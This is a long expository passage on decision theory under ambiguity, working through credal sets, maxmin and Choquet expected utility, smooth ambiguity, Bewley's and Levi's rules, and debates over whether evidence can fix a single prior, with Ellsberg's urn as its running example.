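An event's *lower* and *upper* probabilities are the lowest and highest probabilities that the set gives it. Black and yellow each have a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3. These intervals leave out the person's belief that every extra black ball means one fewer yellow ball, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy represents belief with the whole set rather than the intervals.

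A credal set does not by itself determine a choice. Let $100 have a utility of 100 and $0 a utility of 0. Ellsberg's bets then have these expected utilities:

| Bet | Wins on | Expected utility | Range over the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| II | Black | 100b | 0 to 66.7 |
| III | Red or yellow | 100(1 − b) | 33.3 to 100 |
| IV | Black or yellow | 66.7 | 66.7 |

To choose between bets I and II, the agent must compare a number with a range. Some decision rules reduce every range to a single number, so the agent can rank any two acts, while others leave some acts unranked.

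### Maxmin expected utility

An agent that follows *maxmin expected utility* values each act at its lowest expected utility over the credal set, and chooses the act for which this value is highest. Write C for the credal set and E_P[u(f)] for the expected utility of act f under the measure P. Then

V(f) = the minimum of E_P[u(f)] over all P in C.

Bet I is worth 33.3 and bet II is worth 0, so the agent chooses I. Bet IV is worth 66.7 and bet III is worth 33.3, so it chooses IV. These are Ellsberg's choices. The agent makes them by using a different measure for each ambiguous bet, assuming no black balls for bet II and no yellow balls for bet III.

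Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). They used Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann's framework, in which each act yields a lottery with known odds in each state. An agent can then mix two acts, for example by flipping a fair coin to determine which one pays out. The independence axiom, applied to such mixtures, takes the place of Savage's sure-thing principle. Gilboa and Schmeidler kept ordering, continuity and monotonicity, but replaced independence with two weaker conditions.

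- Certainty-independence. Mixing two acts with a third, in the same proportions, never changes which is better, provided that the third act gives the same lottery in every state.
- Uncertainty aversion. If the agent is indifferent between two acts, it finds any mixture of them at least as good as either.

The urn shows why the first condition has this restriction. A bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0 to the maxmin agent. If a fair coin decides between them, the chance of winning is b/2 + (2/3 − b)/2 = 1/3, whatever the value of b, so the mixture is worth 33.3. The mixture is worth more because each bet hedges the other. Full independence would rule this out, since it requires a mixture of two equally good acts to be exactly as good as each of them. Mixing two acts with the same constant act provides no hedge, so the agent has no reason to rank them differently.

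Together, the conditions imply that a half-and-half mixture is never worth less than the average of its two parts. Gilboa and Schmeidler use this to show that the agent values each act at its lowest expected utility across a set of measures, called the credal set. The set is closed and convex (any weighted average of two members is also a member), and it is unique if the agent prefers some act to another. Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren later derived the rule for Savage's acts, without using lotteries as outcomes.

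Curello and Sinander (2020), in *The preference lattice*, characterize the maxmin rule in a way that makes its pessimism look less arbitrary. In the committee picture of a credal set, each member maximizes expected utility under one measure. The maxmin agent prefers a sure amount to a gamble whenever at least one member does. Of all the agents that are at least as averse to ambiguity as every member, it is the least averse.

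### Giving weight to the best case

An agent that does not want the worst case to decide everything can use *alpha-maxmin*, which also counts the best case. Grant and Kajii (2005), in *Probabilistically Sophisticated Multiple Priors*, write the rule as

V(f) = α × (lowest expected utility of f) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility of f),

where α is a number from 0 to 1. Maxmin is the case α = 1. For the urn, bet II is worth 66.7(1 − α) and bet III is worth 100 − 66.7α. The agent makes Ellsberg's choices if α is above 1/2, is indifferent within each pair if α is exactly 1/2, and prefers the unknown odds both times if α is below 1/2.

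This rule satisfies certainty-independence but can violate uncertainty aversion. If α is 0, the agent values a bet on black and a bet on yellow at 66.7 each, but a coin toss between them at only 33.3. The coin toss removes the ambiguity, which a pessimist would like but this optimistic agent dislikes.

### Capacities that need not add up

*Choquet expected utility*, which Schmeidler axiomatized in 1989, replaces the probability measure with a *capacity* v. A capacity gives each event a number from 0 to 1, gives 0 to the impossible event and 1 to the certain one, and never gives an event less than it gives one of the event's parts. It need not add up, so the numbers for black and for yellow may sum to less than the number for "black or yellow". If the utilities of an act's outcomes, from worst to best, are u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, then

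V(f) = u₁ + (u₂ − u₁)·v(u₂ or better) + (u₃ − u₂)·v(u₃ or better) + …

The agent that squares its probabilities, which has Allais's preferences, values acts this way, with v(E) = P(E)². But a capacity need not come from a probability measure. An agent could instead use each event's lower probability as its capacity: 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow". It would then value Ellsberg's bets as the maxmin agent does.

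The match holds whenever the capacity v is *convex*, meaning that v(A or B) + v(A and B) is at least v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B. Grant and Kajii recall that the Choquet value of an act then equals its lowest expected utility over the capacity's *core*, the set of all measures that give each event at least as much as the capacity does. A Choquet agent with a convex capacity is therefore a maxmin agent whose set of measures is the core.

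Schmeidler's axiom requires independence only for *comonotonic* acts, which never move in opposite directions from one state to another and so can't hedge each other. Bets I and II are not comonotonic, because going from red to black makes the first worse and the second better, so the axiom allows Ellsberg's choices. *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* (2023) examines the opposite restriction, which requires independence only for acts that move in opposite directions, where hedging is greatest. That axiom still implies subjective expected utility. An agent that departs from expected utility in Schmeidler's framework must therefore do so where acts hedge each other.

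Convexity corresponds to uncertainty aversion in Schmeidler's sense. But *A Definition of Uncertainty Aversion* (Epstein 1999) uses two capacities for Ellsberg's urn to show that convexity has little to do with Ellsberg's choices.

| Event | First capacity | Second capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Red (bet I) | 8/24 | 1/12 |
| Black (bet II) | 7/24 | 1/6 |
| Yellow | 7/24 | 1/6 |
| Red or yellow (bet III) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
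| Black or yellow (bet IV) | 13/24 | 1/3 |
| Red or black | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An agent with the first capacity makes Ellsberg's choices, although the capacity is not convex. Its values for red and black sum to 15/24, more than the 12/24 for "red or black". The second capacity is convex, but an agent that uses it prefers the unknown odds in both pairs.

The second agent also gives red only 1/12, although it knows that a third of the balls are red. The economist Klaus Nehring complains that theories which only weaken the sure-thing principle provide little basis for judging whether a departure from probabilistic sophistication is reasoned or arbitrary. Epstein's second capacity supports this complaint. But it supports a single prior less than it may seem to, because an agent that satisfies all of Savage's axioms can also give red a probability of 1/12. In either theory, the requirement to use known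 odds has to come from outside the axioms.

### A probability measure over probability measures

Maxmin and alpha-maxmin depend only on extreme cases, so an agent that uses them ignores how plausible the extremes are. The *smooth ambiguity model*, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji introduced in 2005, gives the agent a probability measure μ over the measures in its credal set. The agent calculates an act's expected utility under each measure, transforms it with an increasing function φ, and averages the results:

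V(f) = μ(P₁)·φ(E_P₁[u(f)]) + μ(P₂)·φ(E_P₂[u(f)]) + …

If φ is curved like a square root, the agent dislikes having its expected utility vary from one measure to another. Suppose φ is the square root and the agent thinks the urn is equally likely to hold 0, 30 or 60 black balls.

- Bet I: √33.3 = 5.77
- Bet II: (√0 + √33.3 + √66.7) / 3 = 4.65
- Bet III: (√100 + √66.7 + √33.3) / 3 = 7.98
- Bet IV: √66.7 = 8.16

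The agent again prefers I to II and IV to III. If φ were linear, the agent would maximize expected utility with the average of the three measures, and would be indifferent between I and II and between III and IV.

This agent has a precise belief about the urn's contents, and on average it gives black a probability of exactly 1/3, the same as red, yet it prefers to bet on red. Evren (2024), in *Second-Order Representations*, explains this by treating the urn as a compound lottery, in which the first stage selects the proportions and the second draws the ball. An agent that combined the probabilities of the two stages would have a single measure over colors and would treat red and black alike. The smooth agent does not reduce the two stages to one, so it violates the sure-thing principle when it bets on colors.

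Ellsberg's choices are therefore compatible with having precise probabilities for everything, including the urn's contents, though not with probabilistic sophistication.

### Rules that leave some acts unranked

Each of the rules so far satisfies ordering (P1) and violates the sure-thing principle (P2). The economist Truman Bewley took the other way out in 1986. On his *unanimity rule*, the agent finds f at least as good as g if and only if

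E_P[u(f)] ≥ E_P[u(g)] for every P in C.

In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) keeps Anscombe and Aumann's axioms except for completeness, the part of the ordering axiom that requires an agent to compare any two acts. He shows that a set of probability measures, each paired with utilities, then represents the agent's preferences. The agent still satisfies independence, which Nau notes implies the sure-thing principle.

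On Bewley's rule, the agent does not rank bets I and II, because II is better if the urn holds more than 30 black balls and worse if it holds fewer. It does not rank III and IV either. Having no ranking differs from being indifferent. If bet II's prize were raised to a utility of 101, an agent that had been indifferent between I and II would now prefer II. For Bewley's agent, the expected utility of II would range from 0 to 67.3, so it would still rank neither bet above the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses this insensitivity to small improvements to answer behaviorists who claim that choices could never reveal the difference between indifference and having no preference.

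The unanimity rule permits Ellsberg's choices but also the opposite ones. Bewley added an assumption of inertia, under which an agent abandons its current position only for something better under every measure. This settles what an agent with an established position should do, but it does not help someone who has just been offered two bets.

The philosopher Isaac Levi applied credal sets to whole menus of options. By his criterion of *E-admissibility*, an option f on a menu M is permissible if and only if

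there is some P in C such that E_P[u(f)] ≥ E_P[u(g)] for every g in M.

Bets I and II are both permissible, and so are III and IV. A person may choose I because it is best if there are fewer than 30 black balls, and then choose IV because it is best if there are more than 30. No single measure strictly favors both choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Katie Steele with the point that a credal set can justify strict preferences for I and IV only if it represents beliefs that are themselves unsettled. If people with these preferences had one precise prior and merely couldn't identify it by introspection, some measure in the set would fit both preferences, but none does.

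The rules permit different choices when there are three options. Suppose an agent can choose a bet on black, a bet on yellow, or a sure prize with a utility of 30.

- Under every measure, at least one of the two bets has an expected utility of 33.3 or more, because at least one of the two colors makes up a third of the urn. The sure prize is never best, so it is not E-admissible.
- Neither bet beats the sure prize under every measure, so an agent that follows the unanimity rule has no preference for either bet over it.
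- Each bet is worth 0 to a maxmin agent, so that agent takes the sure prize.

Levi's criterion thus rules out a choice that maxmin requires. Maxmin seems open to a serious objection here, since the agent picks an option that is not best under any measure it considers possible. A defender can reply that if the agent takes either bet, it may have no chance of winning, while the sure prize is safe whatever the urn holds. This reply has some force as long as the agent cannot toss a coin to choose between the two bets, an option it would value at 33.3.

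The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that incomplete rules will paralyze an agent with incomparable options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this misses the point, since one purpose of credal sets is to represent comparisons that the agent's beliefs leave open. But someone who wants a decision theory to settle every choice will still find Bewley's and Levi's rules unsatisfying. The complete rules do settle every choice, but they let a preference between two acts reverse when the outcome the acts share changes.

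### When many measures behave like one

Ellsberg's choices violate P4*, so an agent who makes them is not probabilistically sophisticated. A maxmin agent with several measures can be probabilistically sophisticated, but only in rare cases.

Marinacci (2002) proved the main result in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Multiple Priors*. Grant and Kajii state it for a maxmin agent with a closed, convex set C of convex-ranged measures. Suppose there is an event to which every measure in C gives the same probability, strictly between 0 and 1. Then the agent is probabilistically sophisticated if and only if it maximizes subjective expected utility. The result also holds for α-maxmin agents, unless α is 1/2.

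The argument is short for maxmin agents. Strzalecki (2011), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Variational Preferences*, uses its second and third steps to prove a more general theorem. Let Q be the single measure by which the agent ranks acts, and let A be the event on which all the measures in C agree. Assume Q(A) is at most 1/2, replacing A with its complement if necessary. Every bet yields a utility of 1 or 0.

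1. A bet on A is worth the agreed probability of A, and a bet against A is worth 1 minus that probability, so the two values sum to 1. Now take any event E with Q(E) = Q(A). A probabilistically sophisticated agent must value the bets on and against E in the same way, so their values also sum to 1. But a maxmin agent values the bet on E at the lowest probability of E in C, and the bet against E at 1 minus the highest. The lowest and highest must therefore be equal, so all the measures agree on E too.
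2. Take two non-overlapping events, F and G, that are equally likely under Q and less likely than A. Add the same further event to both, chosen so that each enlarged event is exactly as likely as A. By step 1, every measure in C gives the two enlarged events the same probability, so it gives F and G the same probability.
3. Divide the states into n pieces that are equally likely under Q. By step 2, every measure in C gives each piece a probability of 1/n. As n grows, this forces every measure in C to give every event the same probability as Q does. The set C therefore contains only Q, and the agent maximizes expected utility.

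Step 1 also explains the exception for alpha-maxmin. When α is 1/2, the values of a bet on an event and a bet against it sum to 1, however much the measures disagree.

Strzalecki restates Marinacci's condition in terms of preferences. A maxmin agent's measures agree on some event of intermediate probability exactly when the agent satisfies independence for bets on some nontrivial event. So if a maxmin agent behaves like an expected utility maximizer for bets on even one such event, it can be probabilistically sophisticated only if it maximizes expected utility for all bets. Such an agent therefore can't combine probabilistic sophistication with Allais's preferences.

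Marinacci regards the condition as mild. Grant and Kajii disagree, and describe all the maxmin agents that are probabilistically sophisticated without maximizing expected utility. The agent that squares its chances is one of them. Its capacity, P(E)², is convex, so the agent follows the maxmin rule with a credal set containing every measure that gives each event E a probability of at least P(E)². If P(E) = 1/2, the measures in the set give E probabilities from 1/4 to 3/4. No event with P(E) strictly between 0 and 1 gets the same probability from every measure, so Marinacci's theorem does not apply.

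Another of their examples starts from a measure P but gives a weight ε to the possibility that P is wrong. The agent values an act at

ε × (utility of the worst outcome) + (1 − ε) × (expected utility under P).

Let ε be 0.05, and let $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1. In Allais's example, the agent prefers the certain million (K), which it values at 0.9, to the lottery L, which it values at 0.856. It also prefers N, valued at 0.095, to M, valued at 0.094. These are Allais's preferences, although the agent has a set of measures and maximizes the lowest expected utility.

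Whether Marinacci's condition is mild depends on what the set C stands for. If C contains the measures the agent considers possible, and the agent accepts that exactly a third of the balls are red, then every measure in C assigns red a probability of one third and the condition holds. Grant and Kajii's agents can be described this way only if they treat even known odds as ambiguous. But Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem establishes only that the agent chooses *as though* it used a set of measures. Grant and Kajii point out that reading this set as the agent's view of the ambiguity assumes that the agent's beliefs and tastes have already been separated.

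### Multiplier preferences

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent were interested in agents that have a favorite probability model Q but fear that it is slightly wrong. Such an agent considers every alternative measure P, but with a penalty that grows as P departs from Q:

V(f) = the minimum over P of E_P[u(f)] + θ·R(P‖Q).

Here R is relative entropy, a measure of how far P is from Q, and θ is a positive number that reflects the agent's confidence in Q. Macroeconomists have used these *multiplier preferences* widely (Laeven and Stadje 2023, *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity*). Multiplier preferences belong to a broader class, *variational preferences*, in which any convex penalty that meets some technical conditions may replace θ·R. Maxmin is the member of this class with no penalty inside the credal set and an infinite one outside it.

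Strzalecki extends Marinacci's theorem to variational preferences. A variational preference is an expected utility preference in Anscombe and Aumann's sense if it is probabilistically sophisticated, satisfies independence for bets on at least one nontrivial event and meets two technical conditions. The theorem does not apply to multiplier preferences because they violate independence for bets on every nontrivial event. Strzalecki credits Fabio Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini with showing that, if Q is finely divisible, multiplier preferences are probabilistically sophisticated but are not expected utility preferences.

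Solving the minimization shows why. The value of an act works out as

V(f) = −θ·ln E_Q[exp(−u(f)/θ)],

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula contains a single measure, Q. If each outcome is a plain prize, as in Savage's framework, then the agent ranks acts exactly as an expected utility maximizer with the measure Q and the utility function −exp(−u/θ) would. To an observer, it looks like someone who has one prior and is more averse to risk than u suggests. If Q gives black and red the same probability, it will not make Ellsberg's choices between bets on the urn.

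Lotteries with known odds can reveal the difference. Let θ be 50, and suppose Q gives rain a probability of 1/2. A bet that pays a utility of 100 if it rains and 0 otherwise is worth −50·ln(½ + ½·exp(−2)) = 28.3. A bet on a fair coin for the same prize has a utility of 50 in every state, so the agent's doubts about Q don't affect its value. The agent therefore prefers the bet on the coin to the bet on rain, although it gives both a 1/2 probability of winning.

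Multiplier preferences, like the other theories in Anscombe and Aumann's framework, reduce to expected utility when all the odds are known. Laeven and Stadje consider this a defect because it excludes Allais's preferences about lotteries with known odds. In their own theory, the agent first distorts the known odds, like the agent that squares its chances, and then takes a penalized minimum over measures for the ambiguous states. Dean and Ortoleva, in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, also combine multiple measures with distorted odds, using the worst of a set of distortions. An agent can therefore give up a single measure, expected utility for known odds, or both.

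### What choices reveal about an agent's priors

An agent's choices can show that it does not rank acts by a single probability measure, as the choices in Ellsberg's urn example do for anyone who accepts the description of the urn. But choices that fit a single measure do not show that the agent's beliefs consist of one. For example, the preferences of the agent that squares its chances can be described exactly by one measure with distorted chances or by many measures and a cautious rule, so no further choice between acts could distinguish the two descriptions.

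When an agent's choices do point to a set of measures, an observer must assume a decision rule to identify the set. Suppose an agent thinks the urn may hold anything from 0 to 60 black balls and follows alpha-maxmin with α = 3/4. It values bet II at 16.7 and bet III at 50. A maxmin agent that thinks there are between 15 and 45 black balls assigns the same values. The two agents also assign the same value to every other act that depends only on the color drawn, because the expected utility of any such act is linear in the number of black balls. Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof that the credal set is unique applies only if the observer already knows that the agent uses maxmin.

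Second-order beliefs raise a similar problem, which Evren addresses by considering the choices an agent makes after receiving new information. Suppose two agents maximize expected utility. One is certain that there are 30 black balls, and the other thinks that 0, 30 and 60 are equally likely. Both give black a probability of 1/3, so they make the same bets on color. If they then learn that the urn holds at most 30 black balls, the first still gives black a probability of 1/3, but the second lowers it to 1/6. Evren proves that if an agent updates its second-order belief by Bayes' rule, its choices after different pieces of information can identify that belief uniquely.

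Even if an agent satisfies all of Savage's axioms, its choices may not reveal its degrees of belief. An observer who sees only choices learns only the product of a state's probability and the utility of an outcome in that state. Suppose one person thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely and values money equally in both. Another thinks rain has a probability of 1/3 but values money twice as much when it rains. For each person, the product is the same for rain and dry weather, so the two make identical choices between monetary bets on the weather. Nau concludes that the usual assumption, that utilities do not depend on the state, is arbitrary and cannot be tested. Savage's theorem therefore fixes a unique measure only given that assumption, and the measure may differ from the agent's true degrees of belief.

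## Whether evidence can single out one prior

Savage's axioms allow an agent facing Ellsberg's urn to give black almost any probability. Any reason to prefer one number presumably comes from the evidence. Critics of single priors argue that evidence often provides no such reason, and that without one an agent shouldn't have an exact probability at all.

1. An agent's beliefs should be no more specific than its evidence warrants.
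2. Some evidence doesn't favor any exact probability over its neighbors.

They conclude that an agent with evidence of this kind should not have one exact prior.

Elga (2010) illustrates the second premise in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, although he rejects the conclusion. If you have tossed a biased coin thousands of times and 83 percent of the tosses landed heads, you should be very close to 83 percent confident of heads next time. You should also be close to 50 percent confident that the number of people born in 1984 was even, though you know almost nothing about that number. But suppose a stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. You have no statistics about such bags and no obvious symmetry to appeal to, so being 54 percent confident that the next object will be toothpaste seems no better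 than being 18 or 91 percent confident. A smarter reasoner with the same evidence would be in the same position.

Gilboa and colleagues ask for the probability that all cydophines are abordites, when you don't know whether these are enzymes, Abelian groups or grammatical structures. Treating true and false as equally likely gives 50 percent. But the cydophines might be a subclass of the abordites, or the reverse, or the two might be disjoint or logically independent, and treating those four possibilities as equally likely gives 25 percent.

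In another of their examples, a government whose experts disagree must decide whether to attack a country that may be building nuclear weapons. If war is the best decision when the probability that the country is building them is 90 percent, but peace is best when it is 20 percent, Gilboa and colleagues think it would be irrational to pick 90 percent and act as though it were known.

Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Clifton expects most people to find this silly, and infers that they already accept some imprecision and that the only question is how much. A reader of the post replied that 0.5 is just as exact, and that the extra digits sound silly because they suggest that new information would hardly change the estimate. The reply is fair, since rounding to 0.5 still leaves an exact probability,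 but it doesn't explain why the friend's probability should be 0.5 rather than 0.51.

### Does an exact probability claim too much?

The philosopher James Joyce defends the first premise with the example of a coin from a factory that makes coins of every possible bias. You have no idea which bias yours has, so you spread your probability evenly over all of them. In 100 tosses, every number of heads from 0 to 100 is then equally likely, so the probability of fewer than 17 heads is 17/101. This is 1/606 more than the 1/6 chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce asks whether you know enough about the coin to call it a mistake to bet on rolling a one instead of on getting fewer than 17 heads.

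Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that imprecise evidence doesn't single out an exact probability, and that having an exact probability doesn't commit you to thinking it does. You can give an event a probability of 17/101 while doubting that your evidence supports this figure. On her view, an exact probability is a fact about the agent's psychology, as an exact blood pressure is a fact about the body, rather than a claim about the event.

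Two people can therefore give heads the same probability and have very different beliefs. Suppose Ann knows a coin is fair. Ben thinks its chance of heads is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss. After three heads in a row, Ann is still at 0.5, but Ben has moved to about 0.70. How readily Ben changes his mind reflects his ignorance, so he doesn't need an inexact probability to express it.

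Many Bayesians add that the first premise rests on a misunderstanding of what a prior is. They hold that a prior represents an agent's uncertainty before the evidence comes in, so it makes little sense to ask which evidence warrants it, and the only question is whether it accurately describes the agent's state of knowledge. Defenders of credal sets can accept this standard and reply that no single prior meets it. Someone who thinks about the stranger's bag may find that 0.3 describes their state of mind no better than 0.35. Each side tends to think that the other has the burden of proof.

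Gilboa and colleagues distinguish two standards for belief. The lower one forbids beliefs that contradict the available data, such as the belief that smoking is harmless. The higher one permits only beliefs that data and reasoning can justify. A prior for the toothpaste meets only the lower standard. The first premise is therefore a strong demand, and someone can reject it without holding that all beliefs are equally good.

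Carr's defense works better for belief than for action. She suggests, as the most conservative view, that an agent should choose according to its probabilities and ignore its doubts about whether they are rational. A government whose probability is 90 percent would then still go to war even if it doubted that figure, and its doubts do not seem to make the decision easier to defend. The alternatives that Gilboa and colleagues consider also have problems. Keeping the peace by default looks like status quo bias, and preparing for the worst case violates the sure-thing principle. They conclude that coherence and justification can conflict, and that some situations may allow no perfectly rational choice.

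### Symmetry and the cube factory

The second premise would be false if some method could always extract an exact prior from the evidence. The oldest candidate is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favor any of them. The maximum-entropy method extends this idea to agents that have some evidence. Out of all the measures that fit the evidence, it selects the one that spreads probability most evenly, meaning the one with the highest value of

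H = −(p₁·ln p₁ + p₂·ln p₂ + …).

For Ellsberg's urn, the evidence fixes red at 1/3, and the method splits the remaining 2/3 equally between black and yellow. But suppose that black balls may be matte or glossy. If the agent counts these as two possibilities, then matte black, glossy black and yellow each get 2/9, and the probability of black rises from 1/3 to 4/9 even though the proportion of black balls hasn't changed.

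Bas van Fraassen's cube factory shows that this can happen even when no description is obviously better than the others. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley 2022) gives a version in which a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 meters, and you know nothing else about their sizes. How likely is the next cube to have sides of 1 meter or less? Bradley compares side length with face area, and the same reasoning applies to volume.

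| Quantity treated as uniform | Possible range | Cubes with sides up to 1 m | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side length | 0 to 2 m | 0 to 1 m | 1/2 |
| Face area | 0 to 4 m² | 0 to 1 m² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 m³ | 0 to 1 m³ | 1/8 |

A cube has sides of at most 1 meter exactly when its faces are at most 1 square meter, so all three rows describe the same event, and no single probability measure can give it three different probabilities.

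A common response, which Bradley attributes to Jon Williamson, is to use the description in which the problem was posed. This gives an exact answer, but two buyers who know the same geometry would have different priors if one buyer's catalog listed side lengths and the other's listed areas.

Bradley thinks the symmetries in the example differ in strength. Geometry gives you a positive reason to treat "sides of at most 1 meter" and "faces of at most 1 square meter" alike, whereas with short and long sides you only lack reasons to treat them differently. If you require only the symmetries backed by positive reasons, many priors remain. A credal set can also satisfy the weaker symmetries if they apply to the set as a whole rather than to each of its members. For example, the set that gives a small cube every probability between 0 and 1 stays the same under all three descriptions.

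Symmetry is more useful for repeated trials such as coin tosses. If the order of the tosses doesn't matter, and some further conditions hold, then after h heads in n tosses the probability of heads on the next one is

(λ/2 + h) / (λ + n).

The larger the positive number λ, the more slowly the agent learns. After 8 heads in 10 tosses, an agent with λ = 2 gives heads a probability of 0.75 and an agent with λ = 100 gives it 0.53, though both began at 1/2. A further symmetry condition would set λ to 0, but an agent with λ = 0 is certain before the first toss that all the tosses will land the same way. Treating every possible sequence of heads and tails as equally likely is no better, because the agent then stays at 1/2 after any run of heads. Bradley regards λ as a matter of taste in how quickly to draw conclusions. If so, even an agent that accepts these symmetries needs something besides evidence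 to fix its prior.

### Solomonoff's universal prior

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that seems to avoid choosing a description by hand. Theorists of AI often use it as a model of ideal prediction. Take a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it random bits. The prior probability of a sequence x is the chance that U's output begins with x:

M_U(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over the programs p that make U's output begin with x.

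Sequences with short programs get high probabilities, so the prior favors simple patterns. (Strictly, M_U is a semimeasure, because some programs stop printing and the probabilities of the possible next bits can then sum to less than 1.)

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, just as the length of a sentence depends on the language. Solomonoff's prior therefore depends on the choice of U, its *reference machine*. The standard reply is that this choice matters only up to a constant factor. If V is another universal machine, and a program of c bits makes U imitate V, then

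M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) · M_V(x) for every sequence x.

The constant c is the same for every x. If we score each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened, an agent that uses U scores at most c bits less in total than one that uses V, however much data they see. When a computable process generates the data, both agents' predictions eventually become accurate.

This settles a question about the long run, but an agent has to make its first decisions before then. The constant c may also be very large. If it is 100, the factor is about 10³⁰.

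Even a tiny constant c leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the prior. For any universal machine V and any computable sequence s, we can build a machine U that prints s when a program begins with 1, and runs the rest of the program on V when it begins with 0. Here c is only 1, yet U gives s a probability of at least 1/2, however arbitrary s is.

Suppose that s matches the real data for the first 1,000 bits but not at the next one, and that V gave those 1,000 bits a probability of 2⁻²⁰. An agent that uses U will expect the next bit to match s, at odds of at least a million to one, and it will be wrong. The bound still holds, because s had made the agent's earlier predictions unusually good. But the bound limits only the total error, so the agent can still be badly wrong on a single prediction, and a great deal may depend on it.

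Whether a machine is simple depends on the language used to describe it. Ruling out such machines as unnatural and insisting on a simple one therefore requires choosing a language, which is the choice the prior was meant to avoid. The universal prior is exact once someone has picked a machine, but evidence doesn't determine which machine to pick.

### Arbitrary points and arbitrary bounds

None of these methods shows that evidence always favors an exact number, so the second premise looks hard to deny. Carr's main objection is that credal sets have the same problem. If the evidence is too vague to support an exact number, it also seems too vague to support two exact bounds. For example, if your probability that the next object is toothpaste should be the interval from 0.2 to 0.8, it is unclear why the upper bound should be 0.8 and not 0.80001.

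If a defender of sets answers that several intervals are permissible, a defender of exact priors can say the same of exact priors, and the evidence no longer counts against having one. Elga thinks a rational agent must have some exact prior but leaves open whether it must be a particular one. In Carr's example, someone promises to pay £100 if a friend wears neon yellow trousers, and the friend turns up in trousers that are only arguably neon yellow. It may be unclear whether the promise binds, but it doesn't follow that the person must pay in some unclear way.

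An agent may be permitted to have an exact prior even when the evidence doesn't single one out. Schoenfield (2012), in *Chilling out on epistemic rationality*, defends imprecise beliefs but separates what we ought to believe from what the evidence supports, partly because what we ought to believe depends on our cognitive capacities. Given this distinction, the original argument needs an extra premise to get from what the evidence supports to what an agent ought to believe.

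Carr's objection about bounds applies to the bag of toothpaste, but it is also much weaker for Ellsberg's urn. There, counting balls supports the bounds of 0 and 2/3 for black in a way that it doesn't support 1/3.

For cases like the bag, a set with vague boundaries may seem more natural. *Vague Credence* (Lyon 2015) combines exact and imprecise probabilities in a single model of beliefs that are often vague. The obvious way to make a set's boundaries vague is to give some of its members more weight than others. Carr argues that such weights function as ordinary probabilities about which beliefs the evidence supports. An agent that bets by the weighted average then bets as though it had a single measure. For instance, Ben's three possible chances of heads average to 0.5, so he bets as Ann does on the first toss.

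Whether weights on a set of priors reduce it to a single prior depends on how the agent uses them. An agent that follows the smooth ambiguity model has exact weights and can still make Ellsberg's choices. But weights do little to help someone avoid unwarranted precision, because a weight of 0.25 needs as much justification as a probability of 0.25.

Exactness also tends to return when the agent has to act. Elga considers a rule that evaluates bets by the midpoint of an interval. If your probability for toothpaste runs from 10 to 80 percent, a ticket that pays $100 for toothpaste is worth exactly $45 to you. He finds this as suspicious as an exact probability of 45 percent. The same complaint applies to maxmin, which values the ticket at exactly $10. Bewley's unanimity rule avoids a single price, but it still needs an exact point at which buying the ticket stops being clearly better than refusing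 it. (Elga's main argument against credal sets, which uses a pair of bets, is about passing up a sure gain and not about evidence.)

### Sets that are too wide to learn

Another way to avoid arbitrary bounds is to use the widest set of priors, which includes every probability from 0 to 1 for each uncertain event. Carr objects that we rarely know objective chances, so almost all our beliefs would be this wide, and we could hardly ever be more confident of one thing than another.

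Such an agent may also be unable to learn, a problem known as *belief inertia*. The agent updates its credal set by updating every member on the same evidence. The widest set includes members that treat each head as a sign that the next toss will land tails, so evidence doesn't narrow the set.

Bradley shows that the problem remains even if every member learns sensibly. Let γ be a member's initial probability of heads, which can be anything strictly between 0 and 1. After h heads in n tosses, that member's probability becomes

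(γλ + h) / (λ + n).

Every such member approaches the coin's true chance if it sees enough tosses. But suppose the set includes every positive λ. After 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, consider two members with λ = 1,000,000:

- If γ = 0.01, the new probability is (10,000 + 800) / 1,001,000 ≈ 0.011.
- If γ = 0.99, it is (990,000 + 800) / 1,001,000 ≈ 0.990.

The evidence has barely moved either of them. It moves members with a larger λ even less, so the set still covers everything between 0 and 1, however long the agent watches the coin.

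Some philosophers suggest removing the members that begin close to 0 or 1. Bradley credits Aron Vallinder with pointing out that this isn't enough. If γ must lie between 0.1 and 0.9, the stubborn members still keep the range from 0.1 to 0.9 after the same 1,000 tosses. Building on work by the statistician Peter Walley, Bradley proposes setting a maximum for λ. The range for heads then runs from h/(n + λ_max) to (h + λ_max)/(n + λ_max).

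| Evidence | λ at most 2 | λ at most 100 | No maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 8 heads in 10 tosses | 0.67 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.98 | 0 to 1 |
| 800 heads in 1,000 tosses | 0.798 to 0.800 | 0.73 to 0.82 | 0 to 1 |

An agent can therefore begin with no view about the next toss and still learn, so belief inertia is not a general objection to credal sets. It does count against using a very wide set to avoid all arbitrary choices. The agent must set a maximum for λ, and before the first toss the evidence doesn't favor a maximum of 2 over a maximum of 100. Bradley thinks that an agent's attitude to epistemic risk can settle which maximum to use. A defender of a single prior could say that the same attitude settles which single value of λ to use.

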